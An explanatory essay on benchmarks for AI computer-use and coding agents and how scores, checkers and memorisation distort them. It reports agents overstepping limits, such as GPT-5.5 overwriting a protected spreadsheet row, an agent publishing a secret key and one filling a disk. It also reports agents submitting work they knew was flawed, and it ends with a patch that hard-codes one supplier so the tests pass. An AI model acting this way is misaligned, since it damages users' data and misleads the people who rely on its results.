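5. The form requires personal details that the instruction doesn't give. They are in an expense report that the user submitted earlier.
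6. The employee gathers the supporting documents from several programs and finds that the evidence is inconsistent. Nothing on the computer settles the matter, so the employee asks the user.
7. The employee reviews the whole claim and submits it.

No single step is difficult, and the agents in the test did many of them correctly. They read the account codes and checked the bank charges, but then submitted claims with wrong fields, missing details or incomplete documents. Claude Opus 4.7 kept track of much of the evidence across many screens, but the claim it submitted had small errors in the daily allowances and attachments, and a finance department would probably send it back.

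### Nine checkpoints out of ten

Such a claim counts as a failure under strict completion, which Epoch AI charts as "binary accuracy", but it still adds to the partial score.

Suppose an agent has to enter and pay an invoice, and the test has ten checkpoints, including the invoice number, the amount, and the account the money comes from. Halfway through, the user's manager writes that the money should come from the project account instead of the office account. The agent doesn't read the message but gets everything else right. Its partial score is 90%, but it has not completed the task because it paid the supplier from the wrong account. Someone in the office then has to find and correct the mistake.

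If this agent attempts ten such jobs, finishes two, and makes one mistake in each of the other eight, its partial score is (2 × 100 + 8 × 90) ÷ 10 = 92%, and its strict completion is 20%. A second agent finishes five jobs and gets stuck early in the other five, meeting four of the ten checkpoints in each. Its partial score is lower, at 70%, but its strict completion is higher, at 50%.

Which agent is more useful depends on how hard its mistakes are to find and fix. A person who knows that the payment account is wrong can correct it in a minute, but the first agent's user knows only that something may be wrong and has to check all ten items in all ten jobs. The second agent's failures are easy to see. Strict completion can be too harsh, because it treats a badly named file like a payment to the wrong company. But strict completion is the closer measure of whether an agent can do the work without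 a person checking or finishing it.

### The first results

The first tests allowed 500 steps per task. These are the best results for each model, with the average cost of one attempt:

| Model | Strict completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |
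| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | about $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | about $2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | about $7 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | about $4 |

The invented example resembles real results. GPT-5.5 met slightly more checkpoints than Opus 4.7 but finished 14 of the 108 tasks, while Opus 4.7 finished about 20. Similarly, when Opus 4.7 could take several actions at once, its strict completion rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, but its partial score stayed at 49%.

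A customer would care most about the cost of a finished job, which is higher than the cost of an attempt. If Opus 4.8 finishes about one task in five at $72 an attempt, each finished job costs about $350. The same calculation gives just under $200 for GPT-5.5. Both figures assume that failed attempts are worth nothing, which is too pessimistic when a person can complete them quickly. They also exclude the cost of finding out which attempts failed. Other scaffolds, such as StateAct with the same Opus 4.8, have since made attempts far cheaper.

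Success fell sharply as the tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison finished more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished any of the longer ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 108 tasks are spread over several lengths, so each group is small. Agents still made progress on the longest tasks, where partial scores stayed high.

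Short tasks could also be hard for agents. The researchers averaged five models' partial scores on each task, and called the task easy for agents if the average was above 70% and hard if it was below 30%. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. Few of the tasks are this short, but the reasons for the difficulty are clear in individual cases. On one booking site, an advertisement moves around the page. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent clicks where its last screenshot showed the close button, which has since moved.

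### What the agents missed

The researchers attribute most of the failures to poor tracking of hidden state, meaning facts that the task depends on but the instruction does not contain, such as the user's personal details in the old expense report. An agent may also have to track many similar items, decide which of two conflicting records is current, or notice that something has changed since it last looked.

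In a task about purchase orders, a new chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading a request, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 left the protected row alone but missed a colleague's approval for one of the purchases. In another task, an application for a visa document, the weaker agents submitted incomplete forms rather than asking the user for the missing financial evidence.

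The scores support this diagnosis less clearly than the examples do. On the ten tasks that change while the agent is working, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had partial scores of about 45% and 46%, only a few points below their averages for all tasks. Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, at 43.9%, on tasks that require visual precision, such as rebuilding a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. A low score on one kind of task also doesn't show what went wrong, because a task can be difficult in several ways. The researchers therefore based their conclusion about hidden state mainly on reading through the runs of three models and noting whether each agent had reached the difficulty in question and failed because of it.

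Agents also did little to correct themselves. Recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% of every model's activity, and Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. Such low figures would be fine if the agents had made few mistakes, but they left at least four fifths of the jobs unfinished and sometimes submitted work after noticing a problem with it. They spent almost 10% of their activity on checking, so the trouble was partly that they didn't reliably act on what they found.

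The researchers report harmful side effects separately from checkpoints, so an agent can meet every checkpoint and still do damage that a user might well consider worse than an unfinished job. In one run, an agent published a software project as the user had asked, but one of the published files contained a secret access key. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing job, which filled the disk.

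### Scores since June

Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the later scores come from different versions of the tasks. XLANG Lab and its collaborators released corrected tasks in August 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported results on the August tasks with two sets of further corrections, some made later by the benchmark's makers and others that Anthropic had reported to them. OpenAI's scores are all partial and are for the offline August tasks without Anthropic's corrections.

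| Model | Strict completion | Partial score | Tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% | August release with further corrections | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | August release with further corrections | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release with further corrections | Anthropic |
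| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 65.7% | August release, offline tasks only | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 70.2% | August release, offline tasks only | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | August release, offline tasks only | OpenAI |

Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists Fable 5.1 at 77.9% above Astra at 72.6%, with no note that the tasks differ. Opus 5 appears in both companies' results, and its score is 5.2 points higher in Anthropic's test than in OpenAI's, which is almost the whole gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra. Fable 5.1 is 2.5 points ahead of Opus 5 in Anthropic's test, and Astra is 2.4 points ahead of it in OpenAI's. By this rough comparison the two models are about equal, though the offline tasks may happen to favour one of them.

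XLANG Lab had warned about this problem when it repaired the first OSWorld, writing that some testers changed tasks to get higher scores, "making scores increasingly opaque and incomparable". Anthropic did more than that warning required by reporting its corrections to the benchmark's makers and retesting its older models under the same conditions. The corrections may well make the test more accurate, but they also change it, and Anthropic says its results should not be compared directly with those on earlier releases.

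The step limit can also affect how models compare. With a limit of 150 steps per task, Yutori lists partial scores of 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Opus 4.7. With 500 steps, the scores are nearly equal, at 49.5% and 49.1%. GPT-5.5 could take several actions in one step and Opus could not, so the tighter limit hurt Opus more. Yutori sells its own agent, which appears in the same table.

Most of the improvement since June must still be real. Fable 5.1's partial score is 23 points higher than Opus 4.8's. The corrected tasks probably explain only part of this gap, since the two results for Opus 5 differ by 5 points. Strict completion has doubled, from about 22 of 108 jobs to about 45, but none of the published pairs of results shows how much the corrections alone raised that figure. Anthropic's safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's scores, because it got a zero on any task in which they intervened.

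The two scores together also show how close the unfinished jobs were to completion. If *S* is strict completion and *P* is the partial score, the average score on unfinished jobs is (*P* − *S*) ÷ (1 − *S*), because every finished job counts as 100%. This average is 43% for Opus 4.8 and 62% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 finishes more jobs and gets further with the rest, but when it fails, it still misses more than a third of the checkpoints on average, so many of its failures must be worse than a single wrong field.

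Agents have also become faster. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. The median time for a skilled person on the full set of tasks is about 96 minutes. An agent that works in the background can take longer than a person and still save them time if the result doesn't need much correction.

These figures are from September. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which is cheaper than Fable 5.1 and up to 30% faster. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a post by the blogger thezvi, recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. The September scores therefore probably understate what the best agents could do by December 2026.

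### Failures that were not failures

All these scores depend on the checkers being right. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified and the rest from four tests of web browsing and office systems. Two language models from different companies independently read each run, with its screenshots. They disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure on 74 runs, about half, which shows how hard it can be to tell what happened in a run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 runs, including all 74, without seeing the models' answers.

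Dong and colleagues found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases, the checker rejected a task the agent had completed, such as correctly listing five books from a discussion forum. In the other seven, the task was impossible. One was to find the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery, and another required a web search that a CAPTCHA blocked. Five more runs were too unclear to judge.

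Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs in WorkArena, which checks records in a business system, but 10 among 57 (17.5%) in OSWorld-Verified, a year after its repair. With so few runs, the true share for OSWorld-Verified could be from about 10% to 29%.

If 17.5% of the failure verdicts on OSWorld-Verified were wrong, Fable 5, which failed 14% of the tasks, would rise from 86.0% to about 88.5%. An agent with a score of 60% would gain 7 points, so the gap between weak and strong agents would shrink. But using the same rate for both may overstate the weak agent's gain relative to the strong agent's. As agents improve, they fail fewer of the tasks that can be done but keep failing the impossible ones, so wrong verdicts may make up a larger share of a strong agent's failures. Differences of a point or two near the top of the leaderboard may therefore be due more to checker errors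 than to the agents' abilities.

The audit can't show whether the true scores are higher overall, because Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures and so could not find cases in which a checker had accepted bad work. In the 122 genuine failures, agents failed more often at planning and at checking their results than at clicking on the right thing. OSWorld 2.0 reports the same pattern.

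They did not examine runs from OSWorld 2.0 itself. Its makers looked for wrongly rejected work before the release, but the corrections in August and Anthropic's additions show that they had not found every error. Strict completion is especially sensitive to such errors. On a task with 27 checkpoints, one faulty checkpoint would turn a finished job into a failure but lower the partial score by only about 4 points. If 15.3% of Fable 5.1's failures on OSWorld 2.0 were also grading errors, its strict completion would rise from 41.7% to about 51%, still leaving almost half of the jobs unfinished.

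## How much of computer work one system covers

A high score on OSWorld shows ability in only a small part of computer work. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorted the content of older benchmarks into 55 fields of professional work, and the first OSWorld covered five of them. OpenAI promised "anything" in its launch line, so it matters how far an agent's ability extends beyond the programs and jobs in one test.

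"General" can mean at least three things here. An agent is general across interfaces if it can operate any device and operating system, across occupations if it can do the computer work of any profession, and for a particular user if it can do every task that person has. An agent can be general in one way but not another. For example, an agent that can operate any phone may be unable to value a lease, and an excellent tax agent that runs only on Linux can't help an accountant who uses a Mac.

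Each meaning requires different evidence. For interfaces, testers need similar tasks on many platforms, with human results for comparison. For occupations, they need tasks that practitioners in many fields have actually done. For one user, the ideal evidence would be a complete record of someone's week, including the tasks nobody would think to give an agent. "Anything you can do" is closest to this last meaning, since few accountants can also design moulds for plastic parts. But OpenAI addressed the claim to everyone, so it is true only if the agent can do every user's tasks.

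No finite test can show that an agent can do all computer work. If an agent's true failure rate is *f*, its chance of passing all *n* tasks drawn at random from some pool is (1 − *f*)^*n*, which drops below 5% once *f* exceeds about 3/*n*. A perfect score on 300 tasks is therefore consistent with a failure rate of about 1%, and a person who hands over 20 jobs a day could still see one fail every week. The score also doesn't measure performance on jobs outside the pool. Benchmarks are better for estimating how much computer work an agent covers and where the gaps are.

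### Six platforms

*OS-Omni*, from November 2026, has 48 tasks on each of six platforms: Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Another 12 tasks involve a desktop computer and an Android phone together. For example, the agent might edit a file on the phone, move it to the desktop, build a document from it and send the results back. Of the 300 tasks, 180 use programs from a custom-built set of 18, which includes versions of a bank, a shop and a travel site. Software then checks whether the final state is right.

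People with basic computer skills, who had not seen the tasks before, needed about 68 steps and 200 seconds for each task. The tasks are short compared with those in OSWorld 2.0, so the results measure the range of work a model can do more than its ability to complete long tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed by people and by the three best of the nine models.

| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
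|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of the rows | 77.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 58.6% |

Agents score slightly below people on average, but the best agent beats people on Linux, the web and Android and is far behind them on Apple's systems. Touchscreens can't fully explain the gap, because Android phones have them too. Training may be part of the reason, since a developer can run thousands of simulated Linux machines or Android phones, while the macOS and iOS tasks need Apple hardware. *OS-Omni* does not test this guess.

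With 48 tasks per platform, each task is worth about two points, so the 33-point gap on iOS is much too large to be luck. The row for desktop and phone has only 12 tasks, so the 25-point lead there is a difference of three tasks.

The set-up may have held the agents back. They worked only through the screen, and at each step they saw the current screenshot and the three most recent steps. Some of their errors look like forgetting. In the imitation bank, one agent made the same transfer twice. On the travel site, another made five bookings but duplicated one and left out another. An agent that kept notes might avoid such mistakes. Even so, Opus 5.5 completed 20 of the 48 iOS tasks and people completed about 36, so people managed some tasks that Opus did not. None of the models compared could handle every interface, though the comparison did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

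### Fifty-five fields of work

Sun and colleagues started from the US government's list of occupations, dropped those whose core work isn't digital, and grouped the rest into 55 fields. More than 250 experts helped them build 1,490 tasks, mostly from projects that had taken days or weeks in the experts' own jobs. In one example, the agent has to place a running cheetah in a video of a race, which means tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. Software scores most results against a hidden reference.

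OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark. That is Astra's partial score on the public tasks, according to *Agents' Last Exam*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark. Astra's strict completion was 34.2%, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 38.2%. The best figure in June was 24.0%, for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

A revised set of 122 public tasks followed in the autumn. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9% strict completion and Astra at 42.6%. The same Astra model scored eight points lower on the earlier version, so scores from the two versions can't be compared. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 47.5% on v1.1.

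The most direct evidence about breadth is a subset of the first version with one task from each of the 55 fields. Opus 5.5 passed 18 of these tasks and Astra passed 17. One task is too few to judge a whole field, but an agent that fails 37 of 55 is not close to covering every profession. These gaps are hard to see in scores for the full set because some fields have many more tasks than others. The revised version has 19 tasks each in business, computing and health but only two in law, so an agent could fail all the legal work and lose less than two points.

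Sun and colleagues sorted the failed runs of Claude Opus 4.7 and traced about three quarters to misunderstanding the job or choosing a wrong approach. The agent could operate the computer well enough but lacked a professional's knowledge of how to do the work. It often wrote a quick script where an expert would have used specialised software.

### Office routines

*Agents' Last Exam* consists of experts' projects, but offices also have many routine tasks that need no special training and involve several programs. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on such tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, which sells software for connecting business programs. The agent can access 47 simulated programs through their APIs, but it has to find the right requests by itself and can't ask anyone questions.

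Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one task in full. The agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team.

1. The customer database has three firms with similar names, and the agent has to pick the right one.
2. A spreadsheet lists an old and a new exchange rate. With the new one, the deal of €120,000 comes to $156,000.
3. Another sheet has an old and a new size category for the customer, and only the new one leads to the right team.
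4. The rule that connects categories to teams is in an email, which the request mentions only as "our routing policy".
5. By the same rule, a second team needs a message if the customer has a serious open complaint. There is one, but it is filed under the parent company.

The software checks that the deal was updated, that the two correct messages were sent, and that three other teams got no message, and the task fails if any of these checks fails.

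In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of such tasks. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4% for Fable 5.2, 42.5% for Opus 5.5 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. In early December, Zapier's best scores by department ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in both marketing and operations.

These results don't show that agents can do about half of all office routines. Shepard and Salimans started with workflows that Zapier's customers had complained about, used language models to turn them into tasks, and added obstacles when the tasks proved too easy. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku scored 97%. Small models also scored 80% to 100% on the hard tasks when given hints about which requests to use. The agents' main difficulty is therefore finding out what the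 job requires. Scores also depend on the scoring rule. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* counts the share of objectives met without violations, and Gemini 4 Neon scores 79.3% on it.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with freelancers who were paid to do the same work. Its 240 projects, most of them from people who work through the hiring platform Upwork, include animated videos, architectural plans, product designs, games and sound editing. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some took more than 100 hours, which raises the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. An agent receives the written brief and input files and has to deliver the finished work.

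Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring sheets, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. So three trained evaluators judge each project separately, and the majority decides. Each evaluator reads the brief, studies the freelancer's version and then examines the agent's, usually in no more than 20 minutes total. They give a 1 if a reasonable client would reject the agent's work or if it satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's, a 2 if it is acceptable and as good as the freelancer's, and a 3 if it is better. If the freelancer's version has small flaws, they forgive similar ones in the agent's. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3.

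The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, and Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every project that had passed. They also checked a sample of 50 rejected projects and found no good work among them. Agreement was probably easier in 2025 than it will be later, because much of the agents' work had obvious faults. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes, and another drew a house whose appearance changed from view to view.

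In that first report, the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of projects and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, automated 0.8%. Manus's six successes accounted for $1,720 of the $143,991 that all the projects had cost, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mainly on cheaper ones. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of the rise came from a better scaffold. Anthropic's figures from November are 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 did about 99 of the 240 projects at least as well as the freelancer, more than twice as many as Fable 5.1. The published figures do not show what share of the total cost these projects made up.

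Results on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* are the strongest evidence so far that one model can do varied professional work to a paying client's standard. However, the index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because models could already do much of it, which lowers the scores. They also left out tutoring, project management and other work that depends on dealing with clients or teammates, which may raise the scores because agents may do worse at it. Human grading is also slow and expensive, so new agents can't be tested often.

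### One person's tasks

Nobody has published a full record of one person's computer work alongside an agent's attempts at all of it. *ShellBench* (2026) comes closer than most tests because its tasks all come from real users' requests for personal purposes. But people tend to ask an agent for things they expect it to manage, so even a representative sample of requests leaves out some of their work. Furze's report of handing over website chores has the same weakness. *AutomationBench* has the opposite bias because it was based on complaints.

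Average coverage is also a poor guide to whether an agent can do everything one user needs. Suppose an agent can do 90% of all kinds of computer task, and a job involves 20 kinds. If the gaps fell at random, the agent would have about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of being able to do all 20. Real gaps cluster, so some users will do much better than this and others worse. Someone who mostly fills in web forms may never need a task the agent can't do, while someone who runs a small business from an iPhone may need several a day.

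### Uneven ability

Critics of the word "general" point to this clustering. Different models lead on different tests, and one model can be strong and weak at tasks that people find about equally hard. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, called this "jagged AGI" in April 2025. Mollick's point was that a model could surpass people at some difficult tasks and still fall for a slightly reworded riddle, so that users need to find out where it can be trusted. The late-2026 scores have the same shape:

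| Test and metric | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, automation rate | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% | – |
| *AutomationBench*, strict completion | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, strict completion | 46.9% | 43.4% | 42.6% | 45.9% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks, partial score | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% | 81.5% |

A change of leader means little when the scores are this close. On *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, only about one task separates GPT-6.2 Astra from third-place Qwen 4. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. Fable 5.2 scores almost twice as high as Astra on the Remote Labor Index but only four points higher on *Agents' Last Exam*, although both tests consist largely of professional projects.

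The clearest case of uneven performance is Gemini 4 Argon, which completed 95.8% of the Linux tasks in *OS-Omni* but 18.8% of the iOS tasks, while people completed about 75% of each. Models can also do poorly within a single profession. On the 50 tax assignments in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. Astra passed 4.8%, although it solves nearly 98% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics questions. To pass, a tax assignment must meet 95% of the grading criteria, so an almost correct return counts as a failure.

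Two models with equal scores may also succeed at different tasks. In April, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed just under 10% of *AutomationBench*, but each failed about 70% of the tasks the other had solved. Some of this may be luck, since a model can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Together they solved about 17%, so a firm that knew which model to use for each task would have completed many more than with either model alone. This supports the premise that models can do a broad range of computer work, but weakens the premise that one model can do all of it.

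Defenders of the claim reply that systems are improving where they are weakest. The best evidence is the rise in the lowest scores, because an average can rise while the worst cases stay bad. On *AutomationBench*, the best score in the weakest department is now 43%, more than four times the best overall score in April. On the hardest group of tasks in the first *Agents' Last Exam*, the top strict completion rate rose from 2.6% in June to 15.8% with Opus 5.5, or six of 38 tasks.

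New weak spots keep turning up, partly because researchers look for them. Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder on purpose, and *OS-Omni* plans a harder set with each release. A low score on a new benchmark therefore doesn't prove that agents fail at everyday work. But agents also fail at ordinary iPhone tasks and tax returns, so they can't do everything a person can. Agents with such uneven results can still be very useful and improve rapidly, but a high average score doesn't assure a buyer that an agent will manage the buyer's own work.

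### A signature, a colleague and a month's wait

Some jobs raise difficulties that these tests don't measure. Suppose a company director wants an agent to file the firm's tax return, which requires the director's signature. The agent can collect the figures, fill in the form and click "Sign". But by signing, the director declares that the return is correct, and is liable if it isn't. If the director has never looked at the return, the agent's click does not make that declaration true. A more capable model would leave fewer errors in the return, but the director would still be liable for them. The agent can therefore do all the work up to the signature, but for legal reasons a person has to take the last step.

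Knowledge that only a colleague has is a different kind of obstacle. For example, someone in purchasing may have agreed by phone to send back half of a delivery from Harrow, so that the firm owes only half of the invoice, and no file mentions this. An agent that pays the full amount makes a mistake that a new employee might also make. The agent can send messages, but to get this right it would have to suspect that something is missing, work out who might know, ask that person and wait for the answer. OpenAI reports that Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and that in Codex it can continue with other work while it waits. However, those questions go to the user, who may not know about the phone call either.

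The big tests of professional work barely measure this ability. *AutomationBench* does not allow questions, and agents in the first runs of the Remote Labor Index were instructed not to ask any. An agent could score high on either without ever noticing that it lacks information.

The remaining case is work whose success nobody can check for a month. A shop owner may want a website rewritten to rank higher in search results, which can take weeks. An agent can rewrite the pages and may do it well. But Mazeika and colleagues excluded this kind of work because evaluators could not judge it on the spot, and both *Agents' Last Exam* and *AutomationBench* include only tasks whose results can be checked at once. Agents may also be weaker at such work, because Sun and colleagues observe that progress tends to speed up once a field has a widely used test with checkable answers, and fields with slow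 results are hard to test like this. The shop owner could let an agent rewrite half of the pages and compare the two halves after a month or two, but by then the model may be out of date, since less than three months passed between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

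## Writing software

Programming is an especially important skill because a model that could write any program could perhaps make up for everything else it does badly. For example, an agent that can't use an iPhone might still write a program that can. Whether agents program that well depends on what counts as success. It could mean passing a given set of tests, writing a change that a program's maintainers would accept, building a whole working system, or building one that stays easy to repair and extend as its users ask for more. Passing tests is the easiest of these to measure, and by 2026 agents were very good at it.

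### Why programming suits agents

A program is text, so a language model can read and write it directly, without screenshots or coordinates. Testing a program is also quick. A programmer who has changed how an accounting program reads dates can run several hundred small tests in a minute or so, each comparing the output for a given input with the right answer. An agent can do the same after every edit, and the error message often shows which line is faulty. A shop owner who wants to rank higher in search results has to wait weeks for comparable feedback.

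Programmers also keep their code under version control, usually with a tool called Git, which records every saved change. If an edit breaks something, one command brings back the earlier version, so an agent can try things at little risk. It can't undo a payment to the wrong supplier that way. Version control also lets many people or agents work on separate copies of the same code and combine their changes later.

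### Passing the tests

For about two years, SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of programming agents. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with an issue, a user's report of a bug or missing feature, that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the developers' fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Two groups of tests that the agent has not seen then check its changes. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second pass on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the fix has broken nothing they cover. The agent solves the problem only if every test passes.

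Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes some precautions against cheating. The agent has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human repair.

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. OpenAI, which had created the Verified set from an older and messier collection, wanted to know why the remaining problems were so hard to solve. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers examined 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

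In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one fix to the code-checking tool Pylint added a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description didn't mention that name, but the tests tried to load the function, so any solution that called it something else failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the problem description didn't mention. The developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

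These percentages come to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no agent could solve any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, barely above the record. This limit is a rough estimate because OpenAI calls some of the flawed problems extremely difficult rather than impossible, and it did not audit the other 362 problems.

Agents could also do well by remembering repairs from their training. The projects are public, so their code and repairs end up in the text developers use to train models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the benchmark's repairs or problem descriptions. Gemini could do this when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not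 specify, and the model's written reasoning drew on a later version of the software that included it. Memory helps most when a test is unfair, so further gains near the ceiling might have reflected little except how much of the benchmark a model had seen.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, which had once estimated that 5–10% of the problems contained errors, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A later OpenAI audit attributes part of the problem to the tests' origin. Developers wrote each test to check a particular change, so they had no reason to allow for every other correct way of making it.

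Testing agents on private code reduces the chance that they have memorised the answers. The data company Snowflake built a test from 65 changes made by its own engineers, nearly all in a codebase of 17 million lines, not counting tests. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that its best agent, running Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three tries. The success rate on a single try is probably lower. Across the agents Snowflake tested, 80% of attempts passed when the change involved only Java, and 55% when it involved both Java and C++. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that agents pass tests only on code they have memorised.

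Newer public tests are harder. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the command-line test that Ma and colleagues used. The agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The replacement must give the same answers as the original, even in odd cases such as an empty network, and must decide whether two networks have the same structure at least 5,000 times as fast on average.

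According to thezvi, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 66.4%, and GPT-6.1 Sol has 58.2% on the public leaderboard. On FrontierSWE v2, another test of programming agents, Anthropic reports 69.9% for Fable 5.2 and 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1, released ten weeks before Fable 5.2, scored about 12 points lower on Terminal-Bench and 14 points lower on FrontierSWE. Progress this fast suggests that both tests will stop being useful, as SWE-bench Verified did, though for the better reason that models will have mastered them.

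### Getting a change accepted

Most shared software has maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to accept. They run the tests, but they also read the code because they will have to maintain it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had adopted. They did not know whether a person or an AI agent had written each change.

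The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so some rejections must reflect differences in taste between reviewers. METR therefore rescaled the models' acceptance rates so that 68% counted as 100% and 34% counted as 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency.

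The reasons differed in seriousness. Some of the changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed every test but broke code elsewhere in the project or did not really fix the reported bug.

The agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although they would normally require them. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults, so "half" is not a good estimate for Fable 5.2. The gap is better established, since it appeared in all three projects.

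### A patch that passes and should be refused

Suppose an accounting program reads the date 04/05/2026 on the invoice from Harrow as April 5, when Harrow means 4 May. A clerk reports that the invoice has the wrong date. The tests check that this invoice now comes out as 4 May, that an American supplier's invoice with the same digits still comes out as April 5, and that the program still rejects an impossible date. An agent finds the code that reads dates and adds two lines:

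```python
if supplier == "Harrow":
    day_first = True
```

Every test passes and the clerk's invoice is right, but invoices from every other British supplier are still wrong. The program already stores each supplier's country and has a function that works out the date order from it, but the agent didn't use that function. Payment reminders use a separate copy of the date-reading code, which the agent never opened, so the reminder for the clerk's invoice still uses April 5. The fix also depends on the current spelling of the supplier's name, so the original bug will come back when someone corrects it to "Harrow Ltd".

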